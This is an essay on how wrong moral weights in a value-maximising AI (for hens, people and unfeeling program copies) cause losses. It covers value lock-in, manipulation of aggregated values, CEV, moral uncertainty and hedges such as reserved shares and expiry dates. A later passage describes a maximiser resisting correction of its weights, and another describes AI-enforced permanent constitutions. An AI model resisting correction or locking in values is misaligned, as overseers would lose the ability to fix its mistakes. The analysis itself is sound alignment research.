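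We can measure the loss from wrong weights by letting the system choose with its own weights, then scoring its choice with the correct ones. If each person has a weight of 1 and a hen's true weight is 0.332, a system that gives hens no weight picks plan B, which is really worth −132, when plan C would have been worth 1,660. If a hen's true weight is only 0.01 but the system uses 0.332, it picks plan C, worth 50, over plan B, worth 190. In a third case, the system gives a weight of 0.001 to each of 10 million copies of a program that feels nothing. Option D then scores 10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 5,000 but has no real value.

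| True weights | Weights the system uses | Choice | True value | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen 0.332 | Hen 0 | B | −132 | 1,660 (C) | 1,792 |
| Hen 0.01 | Hen 0.332 | C | 50 | 190 (B) | 140 |
| Hen 0.332, copy 0 | Hen 0.332, copy 0.001 | D | 0 | 1,660 (C) | 1,660 |

The loss from ignoring the hens is almost 13 times the loss from overcounting them, but that ratio depends on the numbers in the example. Plans B and C tie when a hen's weight is 1/30, and the loss from choosing the wrong one is 6,000 times the distance between the true weight and 1/30. Since a weight cannot fall below zero, the loss from overcounting hens is never more than 200 here, while the loss from ignoring them can reach 5,800. With 500 hens instead of 10,000, the tie would move to 2/3, and overcounting would have the larger maximum loss, at 200 compared with 100 for ignoring them.

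With a fixed list of plans, the size of the error hardly matters. A system that uses a weight of 0.03 for hens makes the same choice between B and C as one that uses 0. But a powerful maximiser can invent new plans. Suppose it finds a variant of plan B that raises each person's gain from 0.2 to 0.201 by bringing every hen down to −1, the worst she can feel. A system that gives hens no weight scores the variant at 201 and prefers it to plan B. If a hen's true weight is 0.332, the variant is worth 201 − 3,320 = −3,119. Even a weight of 0.01 would have prevented this, because the variant would have scored 101 against 190 for plan B. More generally, a system will use up anything it gives zero weight if that raises its score at all, and the more thoroughly it searches, the more likely it is to find a way to do so.

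Overcounting also gets worse as the system searches more options. Suppose engineers assign weights to 1,000 kinds of program, none of which feels anything. They correctly give 999 kinds zero weight but give the last a positive weight. The system will fill its servers with that kind. A maximiser makes more of whatever its designers have overvalued, but it harms the beings they have undervalued only when doing so serves its objective.

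### Leaving out sufferers and displacing people

Baum gives a realistic example of a system that leaves out beings who suffer. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. If such robots learned their values only from humans, they could continue the mistreatment of the animals even if nobody involved wanted the animals to suffer. They might also make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals, since the robots would follow the management's wishes.

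The opposite mistake is to take resources from people and give them to programs that feel nothing. At worst, this ends all welfare, and the total falls to zero. Leaving out beings that suffer can push the total below zero, with no lower limit if the system can keep creating them, which is why the suffering-risk argument for including them is so strong. But either mistake can be the worse one, because falling to zero can also be an enormous loss. If people would otherwise have had a future worth a trillion units, replacing them with unfeeling programs loses all of it, while a future in which people flourish but neglected animals suffer 100 billion units of harm loses far less.

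The two errors also differ in whether anyone is left to notice them. If a system ignores hens, people can still study hens and argue for them, although people also benefit from cheap eggs and may be slow to listen. If it replaces people with programs that feel nothing, there may be nobody left to discover the mistake, and the programs might even produce text describing themselves as happy.

People can stop the neglect of hens for as long as they have some control, although this won't make up for what the hens have already suffered. They cannot reverse their own extinction. This seems a good reason to require stronger evidence for taking resources from people to benefit a new kind of mind than for refusing to hurt it. People usually lose little by not running a program that might be in pain, but running 10 million copies because they might be happy can prevent everything that people would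 have done with the hardware.

### How weights become permanent

If the organisation chooses between plans B and C once a year, ignoring the hens causes a loss of 1,792 when someone corrects the weight after a year, and almost 1.8 million when nobody corrects it for 1,000 years. An error's duration may therefore matter more than its size.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government without rivals might do it:

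1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI authority over the robots that police the country and fight its wars.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. If the constitution gives hens no weight, its drafters will confirm that hens have none.

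Values have changed in the past partly because rulers died and their successors disagreed with them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government could also design digital citizens who approve of its rule, and people who can edit their own minds might make a favourite belief unshakeable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could let countries make commitments that bind them indefinitely, so weights that diplomats agree on in a hurry could stay in force after everyone who negotiated them has died.

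Weights can also become permanent without anyone planning it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems take too little account of digital sentience in 2026. By 2050 people recognise its importance, but the systems are too entrenched to change. The case is plausible, since institutions often keep old rules when too much else depends on them.

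Sceptics can point out that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competition in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. Even so, the harm from a bad weight could last a billion years. Hanson also notes that MacAskill wants a central power able to stop change for a while, to keep one culture from crowding out the others. This is a more serious worry, because such a power might be strong enough to make its own weights permanent.

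### Manipulating the count

Weights can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Baum's 2024 paper for GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines how people could manipulate a system that follows society's aggregate values. He defines manipulation as any action that changes those values so that the outcome suits the person acting. It can take place while designers are choosing the rules or after the rules are in place:

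| | While choosing the rules | Once the rules are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | – |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change in how the system combines values as a change in its design.

In the running example, people choose plan B over plan A by 900 votes to 100. Members who wanted plan A could keep 801 outsiders from voting and win by 100 to 99. They could also put all 900 outsiders in one district, divide themselves between two others, and give each district one vote. Even without an unfair rule, designers can work out which of several ethically defensible rules for standing, measurement and aggregation favours them, and then defend it on principle.

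In Baum's most alarming example, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first builds a powerful system that gives standing to everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's population, so the system follows the values of the survivors. An attacker that misjudged the effects, for instance by causing a nuclear winter, could also destroy itself. A designer could weaken the motive to attack by fixing the list of people who count before announcing the system, and by continuing to count those who die afterwards.

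Past killings have already affected whose values would be counted, so today's population is not a neutral starting point. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to non-humans and future generations than other populations do, and that many more Indigenous people would be alive today if there had been no genocide. Imported diseases make it hard to say how many more. A system that faithfully aggregated the values of everyone now alive would therefore probably give hens less weight than it would have without the genocide.

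CEV may be less vulnerable to propaganda than a poll, because it predicts what people would think if they were better informed. But it does not protect people killed before the system could consult them. If some voters were digital, a single cyberattack might also change the views of a million identical copies at once.

Some manipulation is good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing. Baum argues that a social choice system's own rules cannot always separate good manipulation from bad. If the rule is to count all living adults, murdering some of them does not break it, because the dead no longer have standing. The law forbids murder, but under a dictatorship the law does not come from a social choice. Designers therefore need a standard that does not depend on the count.

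Baum suggests a hybrid that mainly maximises total experienced welfare and follows society's values wherever doing so would not significantly reduce that total. With a hen's weight at 0.332, it would choose plan C whatever the people wanted, and perhaps let them vote on where to build the aviaries. This would protect the hens from a rigged vote, but almost everything would then depend on the figure of 0.332. Baum recognises that people could also manipulate a welfare maximiser by changing beings' capacity for experience. An owner who made his digital mind feel ten times as intensely could attract resources without needing any votes.

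### Whether a bad start can correct itself

Yudkowsky would guard against wrong weights by letting the system correct its starting point. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building the first superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. They would have needed a procedure that could lead beyond what they already believed, as we do now. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that may one day horrify us. CEV would anticipate such reactions: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Its first round would consult living humans, whose extrapolated volitions could then give citizenship to chimpanzees in the next.

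He also wants the first design to avoid irreversible steps. A system that starts by combining everyone's wishes can later switch to letting each person's volition govern a separate domain, but one that starts with separate domains cannot rewrite the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. This principle is sensible and does not depend on the rest of CEV.

Seth Baum's objection to letting the AI work out who counts applies here too. Moret points out that CEV leaves open what people value but fixes whose values are included. Suppose the 1,000 people in the example, after long reflection, decide against giving hens a vote. If the first round had also included extrapolated versions of the 10,000 hens, the decision might have gone the other way. Each choice of whom to include at the start could then lead to a result that supports it, so neither result would show which choice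 was right.

Baum's example of men voting to give women the vote shows that a restricted electorate can enlarge itself. But women could argue, march and refuse to cooperate, and hens can't, so hens would depend much more on the voters' reflections.

Yudkowsky accepts that programmers choose the starting point and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He also accepts that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He is willing to live with this as long as people end up somewhere good. That is reasonable for someone included in every starting point, but a being left out of some has more to lose.

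He suggests that CEV could compare possible starting points and see whether one clearly stands out. Suppose it predicted the results of consulting all humans, all mammals, and 1,000 people chosen at random. If all three results gave hens standing, the starting point would matter little in this case. If they disagreed, someone would have to choose between them. Another round of extrapolation could not make that choice for them, because it would also need a starting point.

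*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It discusses a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and the horrors of war. The system counts one consideration for removing the post, the child's dignity, and two for leaving it up, that the photograph is a historical record and that it is in the public domain. If the system permits any option with at least two considerations in its favour, it may only leave the post up. If a single objection rules an option out, it may do neither. Asking the public which rule to use would require deciding whom to ask and how to combine their answers. The paper concludes that social aggregation only moves the moral decision, often to where it is harder to see.

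Seth Baum, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik are right that designers cannot avoid the first choice, but some first choices are easier to correct than others. If a system consulted only humans at first but could not wipe out or permanently harm anyone it had left out, Yudkowsky's later rounds would have a much better chance of correcting that choice.

### Averaging across moral theories

A designer who doubts every answer could average over them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik define the value of an option as the sum of the values that different moral theories give it, each multiplied by the probability of that theory:

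V(a) = p₁·v₁(a) + p₂·v₂(a) + … + pₙ·vₙ(a)

Their full version also averages over uncertainty about the facts. In the running example, let p be the probability that a hen's weight is 0.332 rather than 0.01. Plan B risks a loss of 1,792 if the weight is 0.332, and plan C risks a loss of 140 if it is 0.01. Plan C is therefore better when 1,792p is greater than 140(1 − p), which is when p is above about 7%. A designer who is 90% sure that the weight is 0.01 should still choose plan C.

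Averaging is a good way to take serious minority views into account, but it depends on a common unit, and the two-envelopes problem shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It also gives great influence to improbable theories that imply very high stakes. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that each of the 10 million copies counts as much as a person. Option D then averages 5,000 and wins, although the designer is 99.9% sure that it will achieve nothing. As with other small probabilities, if the one-in-1,000 figure is only a guess, the result deserves little trust.

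### Parliaments and reserved shares

A moral parliament limits the power of improbable theories. A view with a probability of one in 1,000 gets one delegate in 1,000, however many copies it would count, so its delegates cannot control the whole budget unless others agree. This protects against option D better than averaging does. The allocation of seats still needs to change as evidence about sentience improves, or the parliament will preserve its founders' guesses.

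A designer can get some of the same protection more simply by reserving a share of decisions or resources for each view. The table shows the average result per decision when the system faces the choice between B and C many times:

| True weight of a hen | Always B | B five times for every C | Half B, half C | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.332 | −132 | 167 | 764 | 1,660 |
| 0.01 | 190 | 167 | 120 | 50 |

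If the system chooses plan B five times for every plan C, the lowest ratio a trustee for the hens would accept, the result is the same whatever a hen's weight is. As long as the same hens live through all six decisions, they end up where they started and only the people gain. But if a hen's weight is 0.332, the system gives up most of what it could have achieved.

Reserved shares fail when one view's share is used to harm what matters under another view. If the half reserved for the humans-only view went to the variant of plan B that makes every hen as miserable as possible, the average at a weight of 0.332 would drop from 764 to about −730. Shares therefore need a rule against harming others, including hens. Someone must also set the size of each share, which is again a decision about weights, though an error in a share usually changes the outcome less than an error in the weights used in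 a sum.

### Limits on optimisation

Another hedge is to build a system that maximises less forcefully. Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI, and recommends starting with one that carries out a limited task. A wrong weight does less damage in a system that can only manage a power grid, for example. Yudkowsky also wanted an early system to stop or call a programmer when people's wishes were too inconsistent or unpredictable to extrapolate.

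A designer could apply the same idea to weights. Before acting, the system would check whether its choice changes anywhere within the plausible range. Plan B wins at the bottom of the Rethink Priorities interval for chickens and plan C wins at the top, so the system would ask people to decide. It could reject the variant that brings every hen down to −1 without asking, because that variant beats plan B only if a hen's weight is below 1/9,000, far under the interval's lower end of 0.002. This seems a very useful safeguard, because it rules out the cruellest bargains while leaving the real disagreements to people.

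But asking takes time, and the people whom the system asks may give hens less weight than the evidence supports. If a hen's weight is really 0.332, the loss is 1,792 for each year they deliberate under plan B. Limits can also have gaps. A rule that requires approval before anyone creates more than 1,000 minds would stop option D but do nothing for animals that already exist.

### Keeping the weights open to revision

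*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed description of human values will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates, so values need continuous revision. Option D is an example, because someone who wrote the weights before minds could be copied would have had no reason to consider copies.

One way to require revision is to give rules an expiry date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. The period could also depend on the amount of computation, which would make sense if digital minds lived through centuries in one calendar year. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under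 interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. MacAskill thinks this approach suits AI rights particularly well, because nobody yet knows enough to settle them.

A maximiser may resist correction of its weights. If a system gives hens no weight, it scores plan B at 200 and plan C at 0. By those weights, correcting it would lower the expected value of every later decision by 200. Yudkowsky describes recognising early in his work that a self-modifying system that maximises a fixed goal will not let anyone tamper with the goal. Designers therefore have to make it correctable from the start.

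A renewal date also lets manipulators time their efforts. If digital minds have votes, a company could run a billion sympathetic copies shortly before the vote on AI rights. Hens, by contrast, cannot ask for a review, however badly they fare under the current weight. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik want people to be able to challenge a system's decisions, but hens would need a trustee with the right to bring a challenge for them.

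Revision also cannot undo anything irreversible that the system has already done. Until the first review, a designer who is unsure of the weights therefore has good reason to forbid actions such as spreading wildlife to other planets, creating vast populations of digital minds, or letting people die out. Reviewing a hen's weight after 20 years can still help the hens alive then, but a review of the copies' weight would come too late for people if the system had already given the copies everything that people needed to live.
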